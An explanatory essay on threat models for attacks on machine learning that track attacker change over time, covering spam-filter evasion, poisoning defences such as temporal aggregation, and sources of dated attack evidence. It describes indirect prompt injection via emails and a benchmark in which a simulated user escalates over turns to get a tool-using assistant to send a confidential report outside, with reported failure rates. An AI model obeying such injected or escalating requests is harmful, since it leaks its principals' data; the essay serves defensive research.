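# Threat models for attacks on machine learning that track how attackers change over time

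## What a threat model contains and why it needs dates

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities against a given system. Security engineers write one to decide which attacks a defence has to withstand. For machine learning systems, which learn their rules from example data, the usual form grew out of work on spam filters. From 2004 on, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for every word) while leaving it readable. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) surveyed the research that followed and described the attacker in three parts, which later taxonomies have largely kept.

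### Goal, knowledge and capability

A company might filter its incoming mail with a model that it retrains every week on the messages its staff mark as spam. An attacker's *goal* is the harm they want to cause. Biggio and Roli distinguish violations of integrity (something gets past the system, which otherwise works as usual), availability (legitimate users can no longer use the system) and privacy (the attacker obtains confidential information about the system, its users or its data). Ordinary spammers want to violate integrity. Goals also differ in breadth, from getting any message into any inbox to getting one forged invoice to a particular accountant.

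*Knowledge* has four components, which Biggio and Roli write as $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$: the training data, the features the model looks at, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. Spammers rarely have the company's mail or the filter's word weights, but they can guess that the filter reads words, and if the company uses open-source software they can study the algorithm. They can then collect similar mail, train a stand-in filter on it and try their messages there first. An attacker who knows all four components is the worst case, and tests against such an attacker give an upper bound on the damage.

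*Capability* covers what the attacker can change. All spammers control their own messages; one who also holds accounts inside the company could mark spam as legitimate and so reach the training data. The changes have limits, since an advert that nobody can read sells nothing. Biggio and Roli combine the three parts in an optimisation problem:

$$\mathcal{D}_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}'_c \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}'_c, \theta)$$

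Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the attacker's original batch of messages, $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ is the set of altered batches within the attacker's capability, and $\mathcal{A}$ scores how well an altered batch $\mathcal{D}'_c$ serves the attacker's goal, given the attacker's knowledge $\theta$. The best attack is the altered batch with the highest score.

Later authors added detail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, list six attacker capabilities, including control of the source code and the ability to send queries. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, add whether the attacker only observes or also interferes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry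 and compared their answers with the threat models of six much-studied attacks. All six attacks were relevant in practice, but researchers tended to assume the attacker had too much access, such as to large fractions of the training data or very many queries. Grosse and colleagues want to add cost as a dimension, but none of these schemes includes a date.

### Five classes of attack

In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output for it. Fawcett's 2003 paper *"In vivo" spam filtering* gives the example "v.ia.g.ra", which most people recognise but a simple word filter misses.

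*Poisoning* means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues date the first such attack on a spam classifier to 2008.

*Model extraction* means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. It is called distillation when the attacker trains a second model on those answers. A spammer with a mailbox behind the filter could send that mailbox thousands of test messages, note which ones arrive, and use the results to train a private copy of the filter to test new spam on.

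A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Cisco's summary of the NIST taxonomy classifies jailbreaks as misuse, in which the attacker wants output that could harm others.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions in a page or document so that a language model reading it obeys them. Any email could carry such instructions to an assistant that reads its owner's mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack under availability, integrity and privacy.

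### What an undated model leaves out

The optimisation problem above has no time variable. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a filter's accuracy against attack strength, measured as the amount of change the attacker may make. This plot shows how far an attack could lower accuracy, but not when, or whether, anyone will try it.

In their account of spam, spammers began putting text inside images in 2005, where text filters could not read it. Volumes of image spam were large in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random visual noise, and defenders trained classifiers on low-level features of the images. Image spam has since declined. A threat model written in 2004 would probably not have included image spam. One written in 2007 would have needed to rank it near the top, and one written ten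 years later could have ranked it much lower.

A defender who tests against the worst case does not need to know which attacks are common at the moment, provided the defence holds against everything in $\Phi$. Biggio and Roli argue along these lines for a proactive approach, in which the designer simulates attacks before deployment instead of waiting for them. But someone still has to decide what $\Phi$ contains, and before 2005 few people would have included pictures of text. Defences that hold against everything in $\Phi$ are also scarce. Vassilev and colleagues describe most mitigations as empirical and limited, and warn that many may fail against new attacker techniques. Defenders therefore have to choose what to fix first, and for that they need to know which methods are becoming more common, which are dying out and how soon attackers will respond to a fix.

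Spam shows how differently attack methods that look alike on paper can change over time. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter made of several hundred hand-written rules. Each rule detects one trick, so the share of messages that match it shows how common that trick was. After the filter began to detect two tricks in 2003, badly forged Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, while illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. An undated threat model would describe both tricks as evasion by an outsider with limited knowledge.

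The same data give a rough idea of how fast spammers respond. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam. Guerra and colleagues take this to mean that spammers quickly dropped the tactics it caught. That is plausible, but the six include a 2009 release whose developers had already seen the 2007 spam, so some of the drop may be because that release was better at catching it.

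### Three time scales

Time does appear in some recent threat models, but "time" there can mean quite different things.

The shortest timescale is the sequence of steps within one attack. *WAPP* (2026), which covers a firewall that learns from live web traffic, specifies whether the traffic comes in bursts, steady streams or repeated waves, and whether the attacker stays static, reacts to what the system does or adapts continuously. The whole sequence can take only a few hours. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated email fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

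Over the longer scale of a deployed model's life, its inputs drift, meaning that they change whether or not an attacker causes it, and the model gets worse. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports tests of this on malware detectors. Without adaptation, detection quality over the test period scored 26.7. Active learning, which updates the detector with selected new samples, raised the score to 49.8, but programs trained to disguise malware still evaded the detector in 88.5% to 98.2% of attempts. Adversarial training, which shows the detector disguised malware in advance, cut evasion to nearly zero but left the score at 29.5. So a remedy for drift may do little against deliberate evasion, and vice versa. (A modified form of active learning scored 49.0 with evasion at 0.6%, so one system can handle both.) The disguising programs stayed fixed throughout, so the attacker learned nothing new as the software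 under attack grew older.

A detector's performance does not always decay over time. *PP3D* (2025) reports that its detector of scam web pages still caught 97.8% of those in a later collection, with false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. On this time scale, too, the dates in a threat model can all refer to changes by the defender. *Timing is Everything* (2026) dates its threat model by the versions of a regularly updated model, which an attacker queries in succession to infer the period in which a given record was part of it.

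The main subject here is the slowest kind of change, which happens across the whole population of attackers over months and years. Fawcett separated two sources of this change in spam: topics come and go, and spammers alter their techniques because filters have improved. In April 2003, for example, a lot of spam advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", but it soon subsided. An attacker population is also a mixture at any given date. The newest filter release was the best match for 60% of the 2010 spam that Guerra and colleagues had, while the previous release was a better match for more than 15%, presumably because some senders still used old software or trusted old tricks.

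Some of these changes are slow. *Characterizing the Evolution of Psychological Tactics and Techniques Exploited by Malicious Emails* (2024) examines 60 malicious emails from each year between 2004 and 2024 and finds that impersonation and invented pretexts became more common. Because the number of emails per year is fixed, the sample shows changes in the mix of techniques but not in the volume of attacks. Other changes take weeks. Microsoft counted 7.6 million phishing emails with QR codes in January 2026, after a 35% fall, and 18.7 million in March. By July, according to Microsoft's abstract as reposted in OffSeq's *Email threat landscape* (2026), several major phishing techniques were in sustained decline and attackers had moved into the chat program Teams. A threat ranking based on the January figures would have placed QR codes too low by March.

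### The temporal profile

A temporal profile is a dated record of which methods a set of attackers uses, how often they use them, how both change, and which events the changes follow. It accompanies the statement of the attackers' goal, knowledge and capability, and has one entry for each combination of attacker group and method. The entry below is an invented example for the company's spam filter.

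| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker group | Who uses the method, or the trait that links their attacks | Senders of fake retail offers who share one mailing kit |
| Method | The technique and its attack class | Evasion: ordinary business prose in the email's code, styled so that the recipient never sees it |
| First-seen date | Earliest confirmed use against the system | 14 March 2025 |
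| Use rate | Attempts per unit of exposure | 42 per million incoming messages in August 2026 |
| Trend | Direction over a stated period | Rising: 11 per million in May, 19 in June, 30 in July |
| Persistence | How long the method has stayed in use | 17 months, with a gap of 14 weeks |
| Preceding events | Dated events shortly before a change | 3 November 2025: filter starts to ignore invisible text; last such message on 24 November. 20 February 2026: new version of the kit on sale; messages return on 2 March |
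| Confidence | How far to trust the other fields | High for the rate (staff checked a sample by hand); low for the group (one shared header) |

Attackers do use this method. Fawcett already described spammers who padded their messages with common words that the email program doesn't display. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, saw more of this "hidden text salting" in the second half of 2024, and Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports over a million phishing attacks using it since April. Barracuda sells email security, and its count is hard to interpret without knowing how much mail the company scanned.

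A defender can see from the invented entry that ignoring invisible text stopped the attack mail for fourteen weeks, that the senders then found a way around this defense, and that their rate has almost quadrupled since May. An undated model would have had the same line in April 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, although there was no such mail in January.

The use rate has to be per unit of exposure because totals also change for other reasons. In one month of mail that Fawcett examined, spam made up from 32% to 90% of a single user's daily messages. A trick's share of all spam could therefore halve while the filter received just as many examples of it.

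A profile entry lists "preceding events" rather than "causes" because an event can come before a change without causing it. Microsoft's record of Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing pages, comes close to a real profile entry. It includes a named group, a first appearance in August 2023, monthly changes in volume and a police-backed takedown in early March 2026. Volume fell by 15% that month, but it had already fallen by 54% in January. Microsoft gives two possible reasons for the January fall, the end of the holidays and an earlier action against a supplier. Microsoft also led the takedown, so it has an interest in the takedown having worked.

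There is no standard format for a temporal profile and no standard procedure for building or using one. The parts come from several fields. Threat intelligence, the work of tracking real attackers, supplies dated sightings, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, supplies names for methods. Malware researchers contribute the time-ordered test, in which they build a defence using only data older than the attacks they test it on. Robustness research contributes some formal definitions that depend on time and the idea of an adaptive attacker, who knows about a defence and designs the attack against it. Forecasting supplies methods for stating predictions and scoring them afterwards.

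Even the trend field, which has the longest history, has no agreed definition. Pu and Webb sorted the spam tricks in their archive into those that died out, those that survived despite the filters, and those with a mixed or erratic course. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages and put 31% of tricks in the surviving group, compared with 13% for Pu and Webb. The two studies used different messages and different filter versions. Pu and Webb had also never published their sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own.

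## Writing time into the threat model

Time causes three problems for the company's spam filter. Spammers may invent a way round it after it goes live. Someone with accounts inside the company may feed the filter mislabelled mail for months. And a single attack may be spread over many messages, each of which looks harmless on its own.

Researchers have proposed different threat models for these problems. A defender mainly worried about new evasion methods needs a deadline for recovering from them, while one who trains on data from outsiders needs a limit on how long poisoning can last. For a language model that holds long conversations, the threat model should at least describe how an attack can unfold.

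### A deadline for recovering from new attacks

In the usual formal account of robustness, the defender picks a training method, the attacker picks an attack from a fixed set, and the defender wins if the model's error under attack stays below a limit. Otherwise the defender loses and the game ends. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that real defenders carry on after a loss, and that it matters how quickly they repair the model. They also doubt that a single fixed model can do well against all present and future attacks. In an earlier benchmark, the best defence had a robustness of 3.3% against the worst attack.

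The threat model therefore makes the attacker's options depend on time. The attacker's *knowledge set*, $K_A(t)$, contains every type of attack that the attacker knows at time $t$. For spam, these might include splitting words with full stops and hiding text from the recipient. The set never shrinks, because an attacker who has discovered a method keeps it, so $K_A(t_1) \subseteq K_A(t_2)$ whenever $t_1 < t_2$.

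Suppose the set gains a new attack at time $t'$. Let $M_t$ be the model in service at time $t$, and let $L(M, K)$ be the error of model $M$ on inputs that the attacker has altered using the attacks in $K$. A defence has *adversarial resilience* if it meets four conditions:

- Against attacks that were already in the set, the error is at most $\delta_k$: $L(M_{t'}, K_A(t)) \le \delta_k$ for $t < t'$.
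- When the new attack arrives, the error is at most $\delta_u$, a looser limit: $L(M_{t'}, K_A(t')) \le \delta_u$.
- After a recovery window of length $\Delta t$, the error is back within the tighter limit: $L(M_{t'+\Delta t}, K_A(t')) \le \delta_k$.
- On ordinary, unaltered inputs, the error never exceeds a separate limit $\delta_c$.

Suppose the company sets $\delta_k$ at 5%, $\delta_u$ at 20% and the recovery window at seven days. On day 100 spammers start using a new disguise, and the filter's error under attack rises to 18%, which is still under 20%, so the defence has not failed yet. The defence passes if the company installs an update on day 105 that cuts the error to 4%, but fails if the same update arrives on day 112, because the error was still 18% on day 107. The update also has to leave ordinary mail alone, so a filter that stops the new spam by blocking every tenth invoice would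 probably break the fourth condition.

*Recovery time* here means the time from attackers' first use of the method until the system again meets its error limit. Strictly, it should start when attackers learn the method, but defenders rarely know that date.

Resilience is hard to achieve because the defender sees only the altered inputs, without the correct labels or the original versions, and the first few attacks may provide too few examples to learn from. Training on a new attack can also remove protection against old ones, and an attacker who knows the filter learns from live mail can poison it. Dai and colleagues therefore define an easier problem, *continual adaptive robustness*, in which the defender also has a knowledge set, $K_D(t)$. Once an attack type enters this set, the defender knows how it works and can produce labelled examples of it from the existing training data.

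When a research group publishes a new attack, the attack enters both sets on the same day. An attack discovered by an attacker enters only $K_A$, and one discovered by the company's security team enters only $K_D$. The recovery window opens when the defender learns of the attack, and the looser limit applies until the window closes. If the company first hears of the new disguise on day 107, the window closes on day 114, so the update on day 112 is in time.

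| What happens after the attack starts on day 100 | Adversarial resilience | Continual adaptive robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Company learns of it on day 102; update on day 105 cuts error from 18% to 4% | Passes | Passes |
| Company learns of it on day 107; update on day 112 cuts error to 4% | Fails on day 107 | Passes |
| Company learns of it on day 100; update on day 112 cuts error to 4% | Fails on day 107 | Fails after day 107 |
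| Company learns of it on day 102; update on day 105 cuts error only to 8% | Fails on day 107 | Fails after day 109 |
| The attack causes 25% error | Fails on day 100 | Fails on day 100 |
| Company never learns of it; error stays at 18% | Fails on day 107 | Passes indefinitely |

The last row shows a weakness of continual adaptive robustness as a measure of security, since a company that never looks for new attacks never starts the clock. Dai and colleagues' definition has a second weakness, which is that the 5% limit applies only while the defender knows every attack that the attackers know. If spammers always have one trick the company doesn't know, the limit never applies, even to tricks the company has known about for years. The company can fix this by adopting a stricter rule than the published one and holding the filter to 5% on every attack it has known about for more than seven days,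 whatever else the attackers have.

Resilience is the better target for a defender who cares about harm to users, since users receive the spam whether or not the company knows about it. Continual adaptive robustness is more useful for judging how well a team updates its model, such as how fast it can retrain after someone publishes an attack. It is also easier to test, because the tester can introduce known attacks one after another and measure accuracy before and after each update. Dai and colleagues warn that some methods may cope better with one order of attacks than another, and that such a test doesn't account for how long each update takes unless the tester measures that too.

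Both definitions concern evasion. Dai and colleagues list jailbreaks, face recognition and filtering social media posts as applications because nobody can specify in advance every way an attacker might rephrase a request or alter a picture.

Both also assume that someone can update the model. If a model ships in a device that nobody will update, a recovery window is meaningless and the threat model has to use fixed sets of attacks for the attacker and defender. The problem is then multi-attack robustness if the two sets contain the same several attacks, or robustness to unforeseen attacks if the attacker's set includes attacks that the defender's does not.

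Anyone using these definitions must decide how $L$ combines several attacks. Suppose the filter misses 2% of messages with split words, 4% with hidden text and 50% with text inside pictures. The average is about 19%, within the looser limit. The worst-case error, which assumes the sender uses the most effective trick for each message, is at least 50%. A further measure lets the sender combine tricks in one message. Dai and colleagues think the worst-case and combined measures are generally more realistic for security, since an attacker who finds a weakness will probably keep exploiting it.

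Their paper argues for a research programme and contains no experiments. It also gives no values for the limits or the recovery window, so the company would have to set these according to how much missed spam it can tolerate. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents a training method that its authors call the first dedicated defence for continual adaptive robustness.

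### A limit on how long poisoning can last

Threat models for poisoning usually limit the number of training examples that the attacker can insert or remove. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that defences can often tolerate only a very small number, such as 0.1% of the data or less, and that attackers can often exceed it with little effort. Someone who poisons data from the web can post more pages, and one person can open many user accounts. But no attacker can move the start of an attack into the past, so Wang and Feizi limit the attacker's time instead.

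Each training example gets a *birth date*, the date on which it became available for collection. This could be the time at which a user created it, the upload date on a website, or the time at which the defender first saw it. Let $D_p$ be the set of examples that the attacker inserted or removed, and let $t_{\text{end}}$ be the last period of data collection. Then

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - \min_{D_p} t + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = \max_{D_p} t - \min_{D_p} t + 1.$$

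*Earliness* measures how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and *duration* measures how long it lasted. Duration describes one attack on one data set, so it differs from persistence, which is how long attackers in general keep using a method.

Suppose the company has just finished collecting data for week 40. An attacker with accounts inside the company marked spam as legitimate in weeks 33, 34 and 36. The earliness is $40 - 33 + 1 = 8$ weeks and the duration is $36 - 33 + 1 = 4$ weeks. Neither figure depends on how many messages the attacker mislabelled.

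Wang and Feizi's defence, *temporal aggregation*, trains a separate model on each period and lets the latest $k$ models vote. Suppose the company keeps 13 weekly models, and that without any poisoning all 13 would recognise a certain scam email as spam. In the worst case, the attack changes the vote of every model whose training data it touched:

| Week | 28–32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
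| Training data | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned | Clean |
| Votes | 5 spam | 1 legitimate | 1 legitimate | 1 spam | 1 legitimate | 4 spam |

Spam still wins by ten votes to three. An attack that lasts six weeks can reach at most six of the 13 models, whichever weeks the attacker chooses, so the verdict on this email is safe against any attack with a duration of up to six weeks. By the same reasoning, it is safe against any attack that began within the last six weeks. The attack in the example began eight weeks ago, so the duration guarantee covers it but the earliness guarantee does not.

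More generally, let $y$ be the winning label, and let $N_y$ be its number of votes among the models too old for the attack to have reached. If each model trains on data up to its own period, an attack with earliness of at most $\tau$ can affect only the newest $\tau$ models. Wang and Feizi prove that it cannot change the verdict if, for every other label $y'$,

$$N_y \ge N_{y'} + \min(\tau, k) + \mathbb{1}[y > y'].$$

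The last term is 1 if a tie would go to $y'$ and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that every model the attacker can reach votes for $y'$. For duration, a similar inequality must hold for every week in which the attack could have begun.

Each model can also train on several periods, which gives it more data but exposes it to attacks in any of those periods. If each model trains on $n$ periods, an attack of duration $\tau$ can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ models. With four weeks of data per model, the four-week attack in the example could affect seven of the 13 models and change the verdict.

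Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. For each of the last 35 months, they tested models trained only on earlier months. With 24 monthly models voting, a "sizable share" of predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. This is close to the limit for a vote of this size, because an attacker who reaches more than 12 of the 24 models can outvote the rest.

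The share is relative to a low baseline, since a model trained on the latest month classified only 54.09% of headlines correctly even without an attack. Training on twelve months of data lowered this slightly, to 53.15%. Accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, presumably because old news is of little help in classifying new stories, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. A defender choosing $n$ therefore has to consider drift and the amount of data as well as the attacker.

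This model suits systems that retrain on a regular schedule using dated data from people the defender cannot vet. It can require little extra computation for training, since the company trains only one new model per period and reuses the others, but all $k$ models have to run for each prediction. Whether a limit of six to nine months is enough depends on how long real poisoning campaigns last, which Wang and Feizi do not measure. An attacker who keeps poisoning the data for longer than the limit can still succeed. The company can also limit time and the number of examples together, and temporal aggregation with a small $n$ gives guarantees for both. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers the related problem of certifying an online learning model against an attacker who adapts the poison as the model learns.

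The guarantees hold only if attackers cannot set birth dates directly. Attackers may choose when to insert an example, or block a genuine one and insert it again later, but they must not be able to make poison inserted in March appear to date from January. The arrival time of the company's mail meets this condition because the company's own server records it, but the date in an email's header does not, because the sender's software writes it. If the company sorted its training data by header date, an attacker could spread a single day's poison over all 13 weeks and win every vote. Web pages have the same problem, since an owner can often change the displayed date, or change the text and leave the date alone. The date the defender first saw a page is safer, provided the defender also kept that version.

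Systems that detect intrusions from a computer's event logs depend on similar assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists what each assumes about its evidence. For instance, RapSheet assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs, and SLEUTH assumes that the audit data is trustworthy, while KRYSTAL states no assumption about this. A poisoning threat model benefits from stating who records each birth date and who could change it.

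### Labels for the course of one attack

Neither of these models describes what happens within a single attack. Only labels do that. They set no limits on the attacker and provide no guarantees, but they help a defender plan realistic tests.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for language models that use tools, for example to search files and send them to people. A second language model plays the user and tries to make the assistant break the rules of a simulated organisation. An attack might begin with a finance analyst asking for a summary of a confidential report, which the rules allow. Some turns later, the analyst asks the assistant to send the report to an outside consultant and, when it refuses, claims management has already approved this. The conversations last 14.7 turns on average.

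The benchmark has 22 attack families, each with one or more labels for how the attack unfolds over time. The paper gives the number of families per label in its text and lists each family's labels in a table, so readers can check the counts.

| Label | Course of the attack | Families according to the text | Families in the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | Goes through phases, such as harmless requests, escalation and then the forbidden request | 14 | 14 |
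| Gradual | Moves towards the forbidden request in small steps | 9 | 9 |
| Delayed | Takes effect some time after the attacker acts | 9 | 1 |
| Adaptive | Each message depends on the assistant's previous answer | 7 | 5 |
| Persistent | Leaves something behind that keeps having an effect, such as a false entry in the assistant's memory | 4 | 1 |
| One-shot | Consists of a single action | 3 | 3 |

The two counts disagree for delayed, adaptive and persistent attacks. There is a similar discrepancy for the family that resembles the example above: its specification has the labels gradual and adaptive, while the full list has gradual and staged. The paper also gives no rule for telling staged attacks from gradual ones. So the labels are useful as vocabulary, but the counts are not reliable enough to build on. Even correct counts would only describe what the researchers put into the benchmark, and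 not how often real attackers do these things. ("Persistent" also means something different here from persistence in a temporal profile.)

The adaptive label probably matters most for testing. Asif and colleagues compared their usual attacker with one that could not see the assistant's previous answer. The adaptive attacker did better against all 13 models, raising the share of attacks in which the assistant did something forbidden from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. GPT-4o also failed more often when the attacker had more turns, in 22% of attacks over the full conversation compared with 5% in a single turn.

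Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. When Asif and colleagues ran each attack set-up once, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the test, failed in 3% of them. When they ran each set-up ten times, it failed at least once in 11% of them. These results are preliminary and come from simulated workplaces. Still, a threat model for an assistant should state how many turns and attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can read the assistant's answers. Leaving these out could make the assistant look several times safer than it is.

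In *WAPP*, timing and adaptation are settings of an attack simulator. Its attacker has six dimensions: goal, volume and spread of sources, timing, skill at crafting inputs, knowledge, and adaptation. The same settings and random seed always produce the same attack records, so a defender could in principle change only the timing, from a short burst to slow traffic, and measure the effect on the firewall. However, the paper does not report its results by timing, so it is unclear which timing pattern is the most dangerous.

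It does test one defence based on time, a filter that stops the firewall from learning any pattern it has seen for less than 12 hours. On its own, this filter removed about a third of the poisoned records but raised resilience only from 0.53 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is best. With all seven filters on, resilience was 0.90, and turning the time filter off did not lower it.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who met the time requirement by spreading poisoned data over more than 12 hours and 60 internet addresses. The attack failed, but only because another filter kept unusual characters out of the learned rules. In a separate test, a defence that included this character filter blocked 12 of 15 legitimate login names.

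A time limit in a threat model is useful only if waiting is burdensome or risky for the attacker. Waiting 12 hours is very little burden, but temporal aggregation can force an attacker to keep going for months, which gives the defender more chances to notice.

### What attackers could do and what they do

Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker's knowledge set only grows, which is reasonable for a single attacker. In the invented profile entry, hidden text disappeared for 14 weeks and then came back. If the company had deleted hidden text from its threat model in January, it would have needed to restore it in March.

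But the set also keeps every trick that spammers have almost abandoned, such as the forged Outlook identifiers in Guerra and colleagues' data. After a few years the set is long and doesn't show what to fix first. Because it records only what attackers could do, a usable profile also has to include how often they use each trick.

Weighting error rates by how often each attack is used, which Dai and colleagues do not propose, can change the result a great deal. Suppose that, per million messages, the filter receives 300 spam messages with split words, 42 with hidden text and one with text in a picture. With the error rates from the earlier example (2%, 4% and 50%), it misses about 2.4% of this spam, compared with an unweighted average of 19% and a worst case of at least 50%. The weighted figure fairly describes the current month's mail, but relying on it alone would be rash, because many senders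 will switch to pictures once they notice that half of their pictures get through. The company therefore also needs the worst-case figure to see how much spam it could miss after a switch.

A single knowledge set also treats all attackers as one. A new attack enters the set on the day researchers publish it, although real attackers may take it up months later or never. The time between publication and first known use is the adoption lag, and a profile should record both dates. Attackers can also lose capabilities. When the police took down Tycoon2FA, the service that rented out phishing pages, some of its customers may have had no way to make their own, so the set of attacks they could use would have shrunk. The formal model does not allow the set to shrink, but separate profile entries for each group of attackers can show such losses.

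Finally, the definitions depend on what counts as a new attack. The entries in Dai and colleagues' knowledge sets are attack spaces, each defined by a type of alteration and a strength, so the same alteration with a higher limit on its size is formally a new entry. The company would face this question on 2 March, when hidden text returned in a form that the filter did not catch. If this is the old method, the 5% limit applies at once and the filter has probably failed, but if it is a new method, the company has a 20% limit and seven days. The company has an interest in calling it new, so it should write down in advance which changes to a method restart the seven days.

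## Collecting dated evidence of attacks

The company's profile dates the return of hidden text to 2 March 2026. Someone had to search the mail server's records to find that date. If they had relied on the first published warning, they would have entered a date in late April.

### Four dates for one attack

An attack method has at least four dates, which people often confuse:

- *Published*: someone makes public a description that others could copy.
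- *First used*: a real attacker uses the method.
- *First detected*: a defender notices it.
- *First reported*: someone describes the attack to people outside the organisation that noticed it.

In the invented example, the seller of the mailing kit advertised its new version on 20 February. The first message arrived on 2 March, so the adoption lag was 10 days. A member of staff noticed one of the messages on 9 March, and a security firm described the trick on 27 April. Anyone who mistook the date of the firm's report for the date of first use would calculate a lag of 66 days, and might think the company had two months to prepare for the next version of the kit.

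An attack can be used before or after it is published. Fawcett described hidden text in 2003 because spammers were already using it. The recorded date of first use can also change if someone finds an earlier case, so "on or before 2 March" is safer than "on 2 March".

Published summaries often leave some of these dates out. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Ray, a program for running machine learning jobs on many computers. In late 2023 Ray's developers dealt with several newly discovered flaws. People disagreed about whether one of them, the lack of authorisation for submitting jobs, was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not cover it. Unknown attackers exploited it over seven months to steal data and computing power. The summary doesn't give the start or end date of this period, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks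 began before or after the flaw became public.

The year in a record's number can also mislead, because the evidence may be older. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces entry AVID-2025-R0002 from the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project. The entry concerns a language model whose judgement of a neutral sentence about a film depends on the country named in it. The entry's evidence is a tweet from March 2022.

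### Logs, decoys and provider reports

A team should start with its own logs. These record the time of each attempt to within seconds, and they include the harmless traffic needed to calculate a use rate. Colter and colleagues list logging among their recommended defences, including logs of queries to a model. Without query logs, nobody could date an attempt at model extraction.

Logs cover only attacks on the organization that keeps them, and they don't flag attacks that the filter missed. The company could trace the hidden text back from 9 March to 2 March only because its server had kept the messages as well as the filter's verdicts. If it deletes mail after 90 days, it can't find a first use more than 90 days before the search.

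Decoy systems make attacks easier to label. A decoy mailbox belongs to nobody, and its address appears only where address-collecting software will find it, so almost everything it receives is unsolicited. The company gets the exact date of each message without sorting spam from real mail. But a decoy will rarely attract attackers who choose their victims individually, such as someone who sends one forged invoice to a particular accountant.

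Decoys could also work for AI agents. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet. OpenClaw is an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. A defender could set up a fake control panel and log every attempt to use it.

Companies that provide language models can see abuse across many customers, but they publish late. For example, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) appeared in June and covers some of the accounts the company banned from March 2025 to March 2026. A ban also comes after the first abuse, often by an unknown amount of time. Such reports miss attackers who used another provider, ran their own model or escaped notice. They may also describe people using AI to attack ordinary computers, which belongs in a different profile from attacks on machine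 learning systems.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, many of them from the press. Most of the incidents are not attacks, such as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian or a trading algorithm contributed to a market crash. Each entry gives an approximate date for the incident, and how long afterward the entry appears depends on when a journalist or volunteer hears about it. The database doesn't include attacks that victims keep quiet about.

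Krawczyk and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company Orange, reviewed this and other sources to see what threat intelligence for AI could use. The fields they would most need for studying attackers, such as intent and the affected stage of the model's life, are optional in the AI Incident Database, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. The AI Vulnerability Database is much smaller. Its public pages list 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports: five from 2022, three from 2023, none from 2024 and two from 2025. These figures reflect only how active the contributors were, so a chart of them would wrongly suggest that AI security problems had almost disappeared.

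Coverage is even thinner for some attack classes, such as malicious model files, for which Krawczyk and colleagues found few documented cases. They reproduce a table of four internet addresses linked to such files, which gives the dates of the first and latest attacks for only two. There is more material on prompt injection, but its quality is uneven. They cite ratings by the security company HiddenLayer, which recommends four datasets, advises caution with two and rejects five, including a collection of 602,000 unlabeled prompts. Datasets like these can help test a detector, but prompts written for a competition are not evidence of what attackers were doing at the time.

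Krawczyk and colleagues also want new *indicators of compromise*, the traces that defenders search for after an attack. Ordinary indicators include file fingerprints and internet addresses. For AI systems, the researchers suggest adding suspicious model weights and unusual patterns in datasets, but these still need to be defined and tested.

Victims may say more about attacks if they can do so privately. Colter and colleagues report that in September 2024 the US non-profit research organisation MITRE launched the AI Incident Sharing website, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports of attacks and accidents. The reports should cover some incidents that never make the news, but outsiders cannot check them, and anonymity may make it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same attack.

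### MITRE ATLAS and its maturity levels

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how they do it). Its case studies show techniques in use, but some describe exercises rather than real attacks.

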